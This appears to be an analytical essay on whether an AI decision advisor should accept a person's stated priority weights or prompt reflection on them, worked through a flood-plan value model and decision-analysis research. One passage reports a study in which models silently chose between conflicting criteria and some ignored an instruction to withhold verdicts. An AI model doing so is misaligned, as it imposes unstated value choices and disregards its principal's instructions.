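# Whether an AI advisor should accept a person's stated priorities or prompt reflection on them

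## What a stated weight means and what an advisor can do with it

People who ask for advice on a hard choice usually want several things, and they often tell the advisor how much each one matters, either loosely ("safety comes first") or as a set of numbers. An AI system can use these priorities to work out the best option, or it can first ask the person to reconsider them. Human advisors met this problem long ago, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from decision analysis, the applied discipline that helps people choose when their goals conflict. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) dates the discipline's name to 1966.

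The *principal* is the person or body that receives the advice and makes the decision. An advisor takes an *accepting stance* if it advises from the principal's stated priorities without questioning them. It takes a *reflective stance* if it asks the principal to examine those priorities and leaves any revision to the principal. Choosing between these stances requires knowing what a stated priority commits the principal to, which can be determined exactly when the priority is numerical.

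### The value model

Suppose a city official has to choose a flood plan and cares about deaths averted, cost and wetland kept. Engineers drew up a long list of plans that would avert 0 to 20 deaths, cost $100m to $200m, and keep 0 to 500 hectares of wetland. Three of those plans are still under consideration. The official tells an AI advisor that deaths averted have a weight of 0.5, cost 0.3 and wetland 0.2.

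The usual way to turn those numbers into a recommendation is a *value model*, which scores each option a by a weighted sum:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here v₁(a) is the option's level on the first goal, rescaled so that the worst level is 0 and the best is 1, and w₁ is that goal's weight. The weights add up to 1. A goal's *range* is the span from the worst level to the best among the options being considered. On a linear scale, a plan that costs $150m is halfway along the cost range, so it gets 0.5.

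| Plan | Deaths averted | Cost | Wetland kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (1.0) | $200m (0.0) | 0 ha (0.0) | 0.50 + 0.00 + 0.00 = 0.50 |
| B | 12 (0.6) | $150m (0.5) | 250 ha (0.5) | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55 |
| C | 4 (0.2) | $110m (0.9) | 500 ha (1.0) | 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.57 |

Plan C scores highest, even though it averts 16 fewer deaths than Plan A and averting deaths carries half of the total weight. The arithmetic is correct. Plan A gets the full score for averting deaths but zero on the other two goals, which together carry the other half.

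But the official may not share the assumptions behind the table. Linear scales make the twentieth life worth as much as the first, which can be a deliberate choice. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes a ranking of dry foods by health risk for two United Nations agencies, in which he kept the scale for disease burden linear so that all patients would count equally. The value of money is often not linear. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer for whom a drop in price from £220,000 to £180,000 accounts for half the value on the price scale, though it covers only 40% of the price range.

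Adding the scores up also requires *preferential independence*, which means that the value of a change in the score on one goal must not depend on how the option scores on the others. Morton's counterexample is a house buyer who wants extra floor space for parties, but only if the price leaves enough money to throw them. Some practitioners check for independence before adding the scores. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), the analysts ask stakeholders whether they accept the independence conditions, and treat the plain sum as one of a wider family of formulas.

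### Why a weight needs a range

Dividing each of the official's weights by the range it covers gives 0.025 points per death averted (0.5 over 20 deaths), 0.003 per million dollars and 0.0004 per hectare. One death averted is therefore worth about $8.3m (0.025 / 0.003), or 62.5 hectares of wetland. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such figures value trade-offs, meaning the gain on one objective needed to make up for a loss on another. Morton compares weights to exchange rates between currencies, and in the value model a weight has no meaning beyond that.

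The exchange rate between two criteria depends on the range over which each is measured, because the range sets the units. Suppose the advisor measures the ranges over the three surviving plans instead of the long list, so that deaths averted now run from 4 to 20 and cost from $110m to $200m. With the same plans and stated weights, A scores 0.50, B scores 0.52 and C scores 0.50, so B now wins. The implied price of a death averted has risen from $8.3m to $9.4m, although nobody has changed their mind. To keep the old price, the official would have to restate the weights as roughly 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, and C would win again.

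The British government's guidance for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family buying a car. The family may rightly regard safety as very important, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, safety should still get a low weight, because the difference between the safest and the least safe car hardly matters to the choice.

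Many people instead read a weight as how important a goal is in general, which Montibeller calls the most common mistake in setting weights. Baron (2000) observes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that people readily say health matters more than money without paying much attention to how much health or how much money. Morton regards "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" as an ill-formed question, whereas a well-formed one asks how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. Fischer found in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* that weights do not change with the range at all when experimenters ask for importance directly.

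The standard remedy is *swing weighting*. The official would imagine a plan that is worst on everything (no deaths averted, $200m, no wetland) and choose which goal to raise from worst to best first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the official rates the others against it. Scores of 100, 60 and 40 would give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Analysts can get the same information with a *trade-off question*, asking how much of one goal the principal would give up for a stated gain on another.

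But the official may not have done this. Riabacke and colleagues also describe point allocation, in which a person divides 100 points among the goals. If someone splits them 50, 30 and 20, the advisor cannot tell from the numbers alone whether that person ignored the ranges or thought hard about 20 lives against $100m.

When a public body states a weight, it can be taking a public position as well as expressing a preference. Montibeller helped Britain's environment department build a tool for ranking animal health threats. The policy makers' swing weights for four kinds of impact clearly differed, with public health the heaviest, but the finished tool gave each 25% because unequal weights would have been hard to defend politically.

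### "Safety matters most"

A principal who gives no numbers leaves even more open. If "safety matters most" means that deaths get a larger weight than either of the other goals, it rules out none of the three plans. Three sets of weights fit that description, and each favors a different plan: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 favor Plan C; 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 favor Plan B; and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 favor Plan A. An advisor who recommends a plan based on that statement alone has assumed something about the weights that the principal didn't say.

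When instructions don't specify how to trade off criteria, AI systems do sometimes choose a trade-off themselves, often without mentioning it. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of answers to simple tasks and a list of criteria, such as completeness and concision. In the cases of interest, each answer was better on at least one criterion, and the instructions did not settle which criterion mattered more. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, picked a winner in 176 of 400 such presentations. In 119 of the 176, it gave no premise that would justify the pick, though its own scores showed the conflict every time. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion".

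When explicitly told to withhold a verdict on conflicts, the model picked a winner in none of the 400. Six smaller models, tested without step-by-step reasoning, had the same rule and still picked winners. Whenever a model made the same choice after the two answers were swapped, it chose the one that won on more criteria, which the instructions had forbidden as a way to decide. In the flood case, counting goals this way would favor C over A by two to one, whatever the official thinks a life is worth. Grading short answers is very different from advising a city, so the rates may not carry over. But in both tasks, the model has to decide without knowing how much each criterion matters.

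### What the advisor can do next

With three weights and three scores, the advisor can simply recommend Plan C, which is the plainest form of the accepting stance. This takes none of the official's time, and it is the right response if the weights mean what they need to mean for the formula to be valid.

The advisor can also recommend C and state what the weights imply. Compared with A, Plan C gives up 16 averted deaths and gains $90m and 500 hectares, with each averted death valued at $8.3m. The advisor could add that a small change in the weights would change the recommendation. If the weight on deaths rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and the other two shrink in proportion, B ranks first, and at 0.56 A does. The advisor is still accepting the official's priorities, because its advice follows from the stated weights, but the official now has the information to reconsider them.

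Or the advisor can take the reflective stance, which means asking a checking question before it recommends anything. It might ask how much the city would pay to avert one more death, or whether choosing C over A seems right. *Considered weights* are the numbers the official settles on after seeing what the original weights lead to and having a fair chance to change them, whether or not they end up different. Questions take time and can influence the answer, so choosing which question to ask, and when, is a separate problem.

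Finally, the advisor can argue for other weights. It might tell the official that $8.3m is too little for a life and that deaths should have a weight of 0.65, which would rank A first. The official still decides, but the advisor is now suggesting which way to change the weights.

Decision analysts have mostly not taken that last step. Montibeller describes the analyst as a neutral facilitator who represents the policy makers' priorities. Guidance on the European environmental platform Oppla applies the same division of roles to AI. Users may have an AI system find and explain inconsistencies in what stakeholders have told them, but should not ask it what the stakeholders' preferences are or which criteria matter most. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, is less restrictive. It lets Claude share its own views, provided that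 Claude respects the user's right to reach a conclusion by their own reasoning.

### Facts, conflicts and values

Evidence can settle some objections to a set of weights, and the advisor should supply it. Suppose the official gave wetland only 0.2 because they believed the city could restore the marsh later for a few million dollars, but the ecologists' reports show that it could not. Montibeller's method separates such factual questions from the weights from the start, since data and experts provide the effects of each option and policy makers provide the weights. A mistake about what a weight is also counts as factual. An official who thinks that 0.5 on deaths guarantees the safest plan will win has misunderstood a formula, and the advisor can explain it without challenging anyone's values. Morton expects decision makers to ask why safety has "such a low weight", and suggests that analysts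 speak of the weight of a swing instead.

Suppose the official has also told the council that the city should pay up to $15m to avert a death, while the weights imply $8.3m. The two figures are inconsistent within the value model, and the choice of plan depends on which one the official revises. If the official keeps the $15m and the stated ratio of cost to wetland, the weights become about 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14, and A becomes the best plan. Only the official can settle this, since no outside evidence does, but the advisor can lay out the conflict without a view on which figure is better. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whom Baron quotes, thought that the analyst must bring such discrepancies to the decision maker's attention. They expected people to resolve them without much distress, because people usually feel surer of some answers than of others. It may also be that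 both answers are sincere and the model is wrong, for example because the official would pay more per life for the first few lives than for the last.

The remaining case is an official who has the facts right, gives consistent answers, and still values an averted death at $8.3m. An advisor that keeps pressing is disputing the official's values. Morton holds that no right answer exists where objectives conflict, which leaves the advisor nothing to correct. It may still have reasons to offer, and people do sometimes change their values when they hear reasons. In practice, it can be hard to separate reporting a fact from arguing about values. "Neighboring cities spend $12m per death averted" would be a fact, if true, but it would serve mainly as an argument that the official's weights are too low.

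### One advisor, many principals

A human consultant who favors wetlands influences a handful of cities, while ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann also measured how AI chats affect people's choices. Their 1,500 participants worked on tasks drawn from a set of 30, said which way they were leaning, and then decided with or without an AI chat. The chatbot flattered people and favored arguments for their initial leaning, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chat. Some of that convergence probably came from better information, since accuracy rose on the tasks that had correct answers, but convergence is harder to welcome on questions of value.

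When many people judge independently, their errors tend to cancel out, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that the errors they take from the same few models add up. Something similar could happen with priorities, because language models show consistent value preferences in everyday dilemmas, according to research reviewed in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026). In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn of a possible "monoculture of advice", in which users take on a model's values without noticing. They do not think this is inevitable, because varied models, personalized systems and distrust of algorithms would all weaken the effect. Anthropic gives the same concern as a reason for Claude to be careful about nudging people towards its own views.

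Each of the advisor's possible responses has larger consequences when it advises many principals. If it argues for heavier weights on safety in every city, it shifts the priorities of a whole country's flood policy. If it silently fills in missing weights by one rule, it does the same without anyone having heard an argument. An advisor that accepts stated weights preserves the differences between principals, but if most of them ignore ranges when they state their weights, it builds the same mistake into all of their plans.

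## The case for accepting the weights as stated

An advisor that recommends Plan C from the official's stated weights, without asking anything first, can defend itself with a short argument:

1. The decision belongs to the principal.
2. The stated weights express what the principal values.
3. The advisor has no better access to those values than the principal has.
4. An advisor that questions the weights puts its own values in their place.
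5. So the advisor should accept the weights as stated.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and each of them is open to a serious objection.

### The premises and their objections

American courts have firmly supported the claim that the decision belongs to the person being advised, at least in medicine. Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* quotes a 1986 ruling that refusing treatment is a moral and philosophical decision that belongs to a competent adult alone, not a medical decision for her doctors. AI companies take a similar position. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concerns and then try to fix it the user's way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan,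 and it breaks the rules if it opens with ethical questions for the user to address first.

But a right to decide doesn't make questions improper. The same court spoke of an "informed" patient, and an official who hears a question and then repeats 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has lost only a minute. A defender of acceptance can reply that authority over a decision includes how to make it and how long to think about it. An advisor that withholds its recommendation until the official justifies the weights makes its help conditional, which is also what is wrong with the tobacco answer. This is a good objection to compulsory questions, but it has little force against a question the official is free to skip.

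It is more doubtful that the weights express the principal's values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 written answers, from people in 75 countries, about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some of those people wanted sourced claims, others expert opinion and others unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, in a survey of about 20 questions that took a median of 13 minutes, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences. Someone who types "safety 0.5" into a chat window may have thought about it no longer than that. Experiments have also found that people make systematic errors when they set weights.

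Even a carefully considered priority can go out of date. Emanuel and Emanuel describe a 65-year-old woman with leukemia who has clearly decided against more chemotherapy if she relapses. She then relapses a few months before the birth of her first grandchild and no longer knows what she wants. A doctor who simply acted on her earlier decision would be making a mistake, even though she was sincere when she made it.

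Defenders of accepting the weights can make a weaker claim, that the weights are imperfect but still the best evidence available. Swing weights that someone has set by comparing 20 lives with $100m are also much more specific than wishes about chatbots in general. But whether the weights are the best evidence available depends on what else the advisor could easily find out, and asking the official one more question often takes little effort.

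The advisor should not rely on its own judgment of what the official values because, according to OpenAI, a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. OpenAI adds that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields such as mathematics, but doesn't by itself determine which trade-offs to make between values. An AI system can be far better than the official at hydrology and still have no special insight into what an averted death is worth to the city.

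One objection is that the advisor knows better than the official what the weights imply, such as the $8.3m price of an averted death. The defender can concede this, because an advisor that accepts the weights can still report the figure, and the figure alone doesn't show whether the official ought to change anything. Acceptance is harder to defend when an assistant has read ten years of the official's memos and noticed that the official always chose safety over wetland. That pattern is real evidence about the official's values, and a long-serving human aide would mention it. The claim that the advisor knows the official's values no better than the official does is therefore strongest when the two have just met.

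The fourth premise, that questioning replaces the principal's values with the advisor's, has some support from medicine. Emanuel and Emanuel warn that doctors short of time may unwittingly impose their own values while trying to articulate the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may go along with it. OpenAI has a related worry about itself. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for a very large number of people.

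The premise is false if taken literally, though, because the official can answer "how much would the city pay to avert one more death?" with $5m as easily as with $15m. Emanuel and Emanuel quote Plato's contrast between a doctor who treats slaves by giving orders and one who treats free people by discussing the illness, learning from the patient and prescribing only after persuading him. The second doctor does much more than ask questions but still leaves the patient to decide.

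A weaker version of the premise, that an advisor can push weights up or down by choosing which ones to question, is harder to dismiss. Suppose it questions only officials whose weights imply less than $10m per death. Some of them will raise the figure, while officials above that threshold will have no new reason to lower theirs. The average across thousands of cities will then rise without the advisor having argued for anything. Asking every official the same question would remove that bias, but it would take up everyone's time.

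The argument gives the advisor good reason not to change the person's weights on its own or to require the person to defend them before it helps, but it does not show that the advisor should never ask about them.

### Private persons and officials

A house buyer who gives the garden twice the weight of the commute needs no justification beyond liking gardens, because the buyer is the one who will live with the commute. The case for deferring to private individuals weakens mainly when other people bear the consequences. Emanuel and Emanuel note that doctors press patients with HIV to practice safer sex to protect their partners, and that few people object.

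An official's weights are different because other people will live with the result, and because the official may not have set them. The 0.2 on wetland could come from a statute, a council vote or an election promise. If it does, an advisor that talks the official out of it also overrides the people who made that law or cast those votes. *Cartography of policy paths* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) holds that weighing public objectives against each other requires fair democratic procedures, and a conversation between one official and an AI system is not one. Accountability is another reason to accept the weights, since voters can blame a mayor for undervaluing safety only if the mayor or the council really chose the figure. This is also why an advisor should have left alone the equal weights in Montibeller's animal health tool, which the department chose because it would have to defend them.

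However, the official's authority comes from the office and doesn't extend to personal hobbies. Suppose half of the weight on wetland is there only because the official enjoys watching birds. Removing that half and scaling up the other two weights in proportion gives weights of about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10. Plan A then scores 0.563, B 0.556 and C 0.516. The official's enjoyment of birdwatching would therefore have led the city to choose a plan that averts 16 fewer deaths than Plan A.

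An advisor can guard against this by asking where the weight comes from. This is a question about authority that often has a factual answer, and asking it requires no opinion about wetland. If the council had formally adopted $15m per averted death, the official would have no authority to use $8.3m, however sincerely they believed in it, and respect for the office would favor Plan A.

Most mandates are much vaguer than that. People who elect a mayor on a green platform have not voted for a weight of 0.2 rather than 0.15, so the mayor has to choose the number. They elected the mayor partly to make that judgment, and an advisor that demanded a legal source for every exact weight would misunderstand the job.

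### Facts from experts, values from politicians

Governments have long argued about how to divide this work between politicians and scientists. Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who study climate policy, take three models from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the technocratic model, experts choose both the goals and the means. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the goals, such as limiting warming to 2°C, and experts work out the means, such as carbon taxes and research spending, without making value judgments. In the pragmatic model, experts, politicians and the public discuss both together. An advisor that accepts a person's stated weights follows the decisionist model on a small scale. This approach has a respectable precedent. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, mostly followed it in 2007, when the panel explored ways to cut emissions but recommended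 no target.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes a more active role that still leaves the values to the principal. His "honest broker" widens or clarifies the choice so that decision-makers can narrow it by their own preferences and values, according to a definition from the book quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. A travel website works similarly when it lists flights without recommending a destination. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. An honest broker would therefore accept the flood official's weights but not necessarily the shortlist, and might ask whether anyone had costed a plan between A and B.

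Pielke doubts that one person can play this role well, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he prefers committees. A single AI model that advises many cities is very different from a committee. Pielke also thinks the right role depends on the situation, and that an approaching tornado calls for a different kind of expert than national abortion policy does. Presumably this is because almost everyone wants to survive the tornado, so there is little to lose by simply telling them where to shelter.

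The standard objection is that facts and values don't separate so cleanly. Edenhofer and Kowarsch point to words such as "risk", "efficiency" and "vulnerability", which both describe and evaluate. *Climate science advice and values* (2024) describes a second version, the argument from inductive risk, which holds that scientists assessing a hypothesis under uncertainty must weigh the consequences of being wrong, and that this brings value judgments into the science.

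This could happen with the flood table. The engineers estimate that Plan B would avert 12 deaths, and it loses to Plan C by 0.55 to 0.57. If they had written 13, B would score 0.575 and win. An engineer who thinks understating a plan's benefits is worse than overstating them might well write 13, and that engineer's values would then have determined which plan won.

The advisor can reduce the problem by reporting that B averts between 10 and 14 deaths, that it beats C in the upper part of that range, and that the official has to decide how cautious to be. Someone still has to choose where the range ends, so some of the engineer's values remain, but they matter less and the official can see where they enter. Edenhofer and Kowarsch insist that facts and values are entangled, but they still distinguish statements meant to describe from statements meant to evaluate. The division of labor seems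 to work as a rough rule, if not as a theory of knowledge.

Their more damaging objection is that, in the decisionist model, politicians fix the goals before anyone knows what achieving them will involve. Edenhofer and Kowarsch imagine a government that adopts the 2°C target and pursues it cheaply with a lot of bioenergy. The crops take up land, which raises emissions and may push up food prices. The government then has to add food security to its goals, may have to change the weights on the others, and may even reconsider the 2°C target. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they conclude that people can judge goals and means only together, in light of what the means would do.

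If they are right, people can state sincere and accurate weights too early. The official who put 0.2 on wetland may have done so before learning that the plan that keeps all 500 hectares averts only 4 deaths. In Edenhofer and Kowarsch's "pragmatic-enlightened model", researchers map several policy paths and their side effects, the public debates them, policymakers choose, and researchers later check what the chosen policy did. This is close to the reflective stance, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch do not conclude that experts should revise the goals themselves. In *Ausbruch aus dem stahlharten Gehäuse der Hörigkeit* (2015), they also recall Max Weber's warning about experts whose proposals appear to have no alternative. Recommending only Plan C, with a score to two decimal places, could easily give that impression.

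### Four models of the doctor's role

Medicine has its own version of this debate, usually described with Emanuel and Emanuel's four models. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) adapts them to search engines, which can act as a customer servant, a librarian, a journalist or a teacher. The last column below applies each model to the flood official.

| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's task | An advisor on the flood plan |
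|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Promote the patient's well-being, whatever the patient now prefers | Settles on Plan A and presents the evidence that favors it |
| Informative | Fixed and known to the patient | Supply the facts and carry out the patient's choice | Scores the plans with the stated weights |
| Interpretive | Unclear and often in conflict | Help the patient work out what they want | Asks what an averted death is worth to the city, and checks the weights against the answer |
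| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argue for the values most worth having | Argues that deaths deserve 0.65 |

The accepting stance is the informative model, and the reflective stance is closest to the interpretive one. A deliberative doctor goes further than the reflective stance by recommending particular values, although the patient still makes the final decision.

Emanuel and Emanuel apply the models to four doctors who have the same test results for a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer, who has recently divorced and gone back to work. The paternalistic doctor tells her to have the lump removed and then have radiation and chemotherapy. The interpretive doctor listens to her and concludes that radiation suits her life at the moment but chemotherapy doesn't. The deliberative doctor urges her to join a clinical trial, partly for the sake of future patients. The informative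 doctor gives her the survival figures and recommends nothing.

Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, had GPT-4 act out all four doctors with the same patient. Its paternalistic doctor recommended removing the whole breast, whereas Emanuel and Emanuel's paternalistic doctor wanted to preserve it. This disagreement casts doubt on the paternalistic model's assumption that doctors can work out objectively what is best. GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, so the exercise shows that it can adopt each style but not how real patients would fare. Zohny and colleagues suggest letting patients choose the style they want, though they admit that some won't know which one suits them. An AI advisor could likewise ask a principal, once, whether they want their weights questioned. Someone who believes that the decision belongs to the principal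 should find that hard to oppose.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They think the informative doctor misunderstands autonomy, which requires people to examine their own values and decide whether to stand by them. Part of their case applies poorly to AI. They point out that patients choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who orders few tests. An official whose city has bought one AI system has no such choice, and the next city may well have bought the same one. Emanuel and Emanuel also accept that the informative model may be right in a walk-in clinic, where doctor and patient meet once and have no time to learn each other's values. Many conversations with AI systems are also single, short meetings.

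### Whether acceptance is neutral

Accepting the official's weights does not make an advisor neutral, because before the official can state any weights, someone has to decide which goals to list, how to measure them and what to call them. If the official has asked an AI system to set up the comparison, the AI system makes those decisions.

Even experts can easily get the list of goals wrong. Montibeller reports that his two-day workshop on dry foods began with only two criteria, international trade and burden of disease. During its discussions, the group added two more, for risks that arise in producing the food and in eating it. He also warns that people leave out fundamental objectives, or add one because it favors an option they already like. Leaving a goal out of a value model in effect gives it a weight of zero. Suppose the flood table had included households forced to move, with a weight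 of 0.1, and that Plan A did best on this goal, Plan C did worst, and Plan B fell halfway between. With the other weights reduced in proportion, A would score 0.55, B 0.545 and C 0.51. An advisor could therefore follow the stated weights faithfully and still decide the outcome by leaving the households out.

The choice of what to measure, and over what range, can also build in a value judgment. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how much they extended life, not by its quality. Zohny and colleagues report that critics called this "machine paternalism". A patient could have accepted every number on the screen without learning that the system had already made a value judgment. In the flood case, measuring the ranges over the three surviving plans was enough to make plan B win.

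The name given to a criterion matters too, since "wetland kept" and "land closed to housing" could describe the same 500 hectares. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale compare AI companies with social media platforms, which presented themselves as neutral while their ranking rules decided what billions of people saw. Pielke calls advocacy presented as science "stealth issue advocacy", and *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology reports that he has accused the IPCC of it. If he is right, the panel was not neutral even though it declined to recommend a target, and an AI advisor will not become neutral by declining to comment on the official's weights.

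None of this automatically favors the reflective stance, because an advisor that asks questions also chooses their wording, and usually asks about the same list of goals. A defender of acceptance can reasonably answer that the advisor should defer to the principal on what the principal decided and be open about what the advisor decided. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* tells models to avoid steering users with an agenda, and OpenAI also wants them to clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. An accepting advisor could tell the official that it had left out displaced households and measured cost from $100m to $200m, and ask whether to change either. If the official says yes, the advisor will have to ask for new weights, because the old ones no longer match the table.

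## Errors in stated weights and the checks that find them

An official who gives new weights for a changed table is probably working them out on the spot, since few people have ever had to decide how 20 deaths compare with $100m. Decision researchers call a preference that is formed while answering, rather than recalled, a *constructed preference*. It depends partly on the question, including details that should make no difference.

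*Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) describes a 1991 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants chose between two jobs, one with a short commute and little company, the other with a longer commute and more company. When they imagined that their current job was isolated but close to home, 70% chose the short commute. When they imagined that it was sociable but far from home, only 33% did. The two jobs on offer were the same each time, but the current job affected which differences felt like losses, and people dislike losses more than they like comparable gains.

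Numerical weights have the same problem. One common method has people give 10 points to the least important goal and score the others above it, while swing weighting starts with 100 points for the most important. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that people move away from either starting number in almost even steps. The same person might give four goals 10, 20, 40 and 70 points under the first method and 70, 80, 90 and 100 under the second. The top goal's weight would then be 0.50 or 0.29, although the ranking is identical. Verbal scales did no better, since people chose "strongly more important" about equally often whether it stood for a ratio of 5 or 2.33 (22% and 18% of answers). Pöyhönen concludes that people's numbers basically express a ranking, whereas the value model treats them as exact ratios.

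Errors in stated weights are harder to define than errors of fact, because no measurement shows what a wetland is worth. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, therefore look for bias in incoherence, where the same person gives answers that can't all fit one set of weights. By asking a checking question, an advisor can learn that two of the official's answers conflict, which the first answer alone could not reveal. The conflict doesn't show which answer is right or what the official's true weight is, because the second answer depends on its question as much as the first did.

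### Weights that ignore the range

Suppose the engineers add a $300m flood plan to the long list, one that would avert 20 deaths and keep 250 hectares of wetland. Costs now run from $100m to $300m, which is twice the old range, so going from the worst cost to the best is worth twice as much as before. If R is a goal's old range and r its new one, and the scales are linear, each weight has to change like this:

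new wᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ/Rᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(rⱼ/Rⱼ)

Doubling the 0.3 on cost gives weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, which become about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15 when divided by their sum of 1.3. These weights still imply $8.3m per averted death, and Plan C still ranks first. An official who repeats the old weights unknowingly doubles the implied dollar value of averting a death, and Plan A ranks first instead.

| How far the official adjusts | Weights (deaths, cost, wetland) | Implied price per death | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
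|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0.38, 0.46, 0.15 | $8.3m | 0.615 | 0.654 | 0.669 |
| About a third of the way | 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 | $12.5m | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.618 |
| Not at all | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | $16.7m | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.585 |

Experiments suggest that most people adjust their weights far less than they should when attribute ranges change. In *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that subjects adjusted less than the theory requires under both methods tested. Their index of range sensitivity is 0 if the weights don't change and 1 if they change by the correct amount. According to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A later study by Gedenk and Sattler had the same mean.

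The way an analyst asks for weights strongly affects how much people take the range into account. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports range-sensitivity scores of 0.12 for direct questions about importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer attributes the differences to how much each task makes people compare amounts of one goal with amounts of another, which a direct question about importance doesn't require.

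The error also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) cite a wind farm study as an example of what can happen when people set weights without considering the ranges. One stakeholder in that study gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117m difference in investment costs.

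Some researchers explain the evidence without assuming that the people answering made a mistake. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, in unpublished work from 1978, also found that weights barely changed with the range. They suggested that people have a plausible range of their own in mind, and are unwilling to change a weight because someone has added or removed an unimportant option. Six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, fit this explanation. The range had no effect on the weights in five of them. The sixth used invented scales that participants couldn't connect with anything they knew, and there the range had a substantial effect, apparently because participants had no range of their own and used the one they were given.

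However, von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better than weights for other ranges. Even if Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt are right, the advisor still doesn't know which range the official had in mind. Suppose the official was thinking of flood projects in general, whose costs range from zero to $300m. On the original table, where costs differ by only $100m, the 0.3 weight on cost should then shrink to 0.1. After rescaling, the weights become about 0.63, 0.13 and 0.25, and Plan A wins. An advisor that puts 0.3 straight into the formula therefore makes a mistake, even though the official hasn't.

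Monat would solve this by changing the scale instead of the weights. The principal names the worst and best imaginable levels of each goal, and the advisor scores the options against those. In his example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and the three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the scale covers only that $200 range, the cheapest car ranks first despite being no better than the others on anything else. Correctly adjusting the weight lowers it to about 0.18, and the most expensive car then ranks first. A scale that runs from the cheapest to the most expensive car the buyer can imagine would give the three prices almost equal scores without any change to the weight. Some analysts make a similar claim for scales that run from "neutral" to "good", though Morton and Fasolo knew of no direct test of it.

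The simplest check is to ask about the range. An advisor can say that the weight on cost covers a difference of $100m and ask whether the official had that range in mind. This takes one sentence and doesn't imply that any goal deserves more weight.

### Splitting a goal, and evening out the weights

Suppose the official lists deaths among residents separately from deaths among rescue workers and gives each 30 points, while cost keeps its 30 and wetland its 20. The two kinds of death now have 60 of the 110 points, which raises their combined weight from 0.50 to 0.55. If each plan averts both kinds in the same proportion, Plan B scores 0.555, A 0.545 and C 0.536, so the change in the list has moved Plan C from first to last.

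The *splitting bias* is people's tendency to give a goal more weight when it is divided into parts. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five experiments on it, and all five found that splitting changed the weights. In some studies this happened even though the experimenters had told people to avoid it. Pöyhönen objects that the early experiments averaged over large groups, which can hide what individuals do. When she and her colleagues looked at individuals, splitting a goal sometimes lowered its weight. She attributes the bias to people giving numbers that express only a ranking, combined with the rule that weights must add up to 1.

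Marttunen and colleagues collected 230 sets of weights from 61 real applications in environmental and energy policy to see whether such biases occur in practice. They couldn't test the splitting bias, since that requires people to weigh the same goals both whole and divided. In most applications, people first weighted a few main goals and then divided each goal's weight among its parts. This produced a different distortion, which the paper calls the *asymmetry bias*. In 71% of the 103 sets where the main goals had unequal numbers of parts, the average weight per part was higher for the goal with the fewest parts than for the goal with the most.

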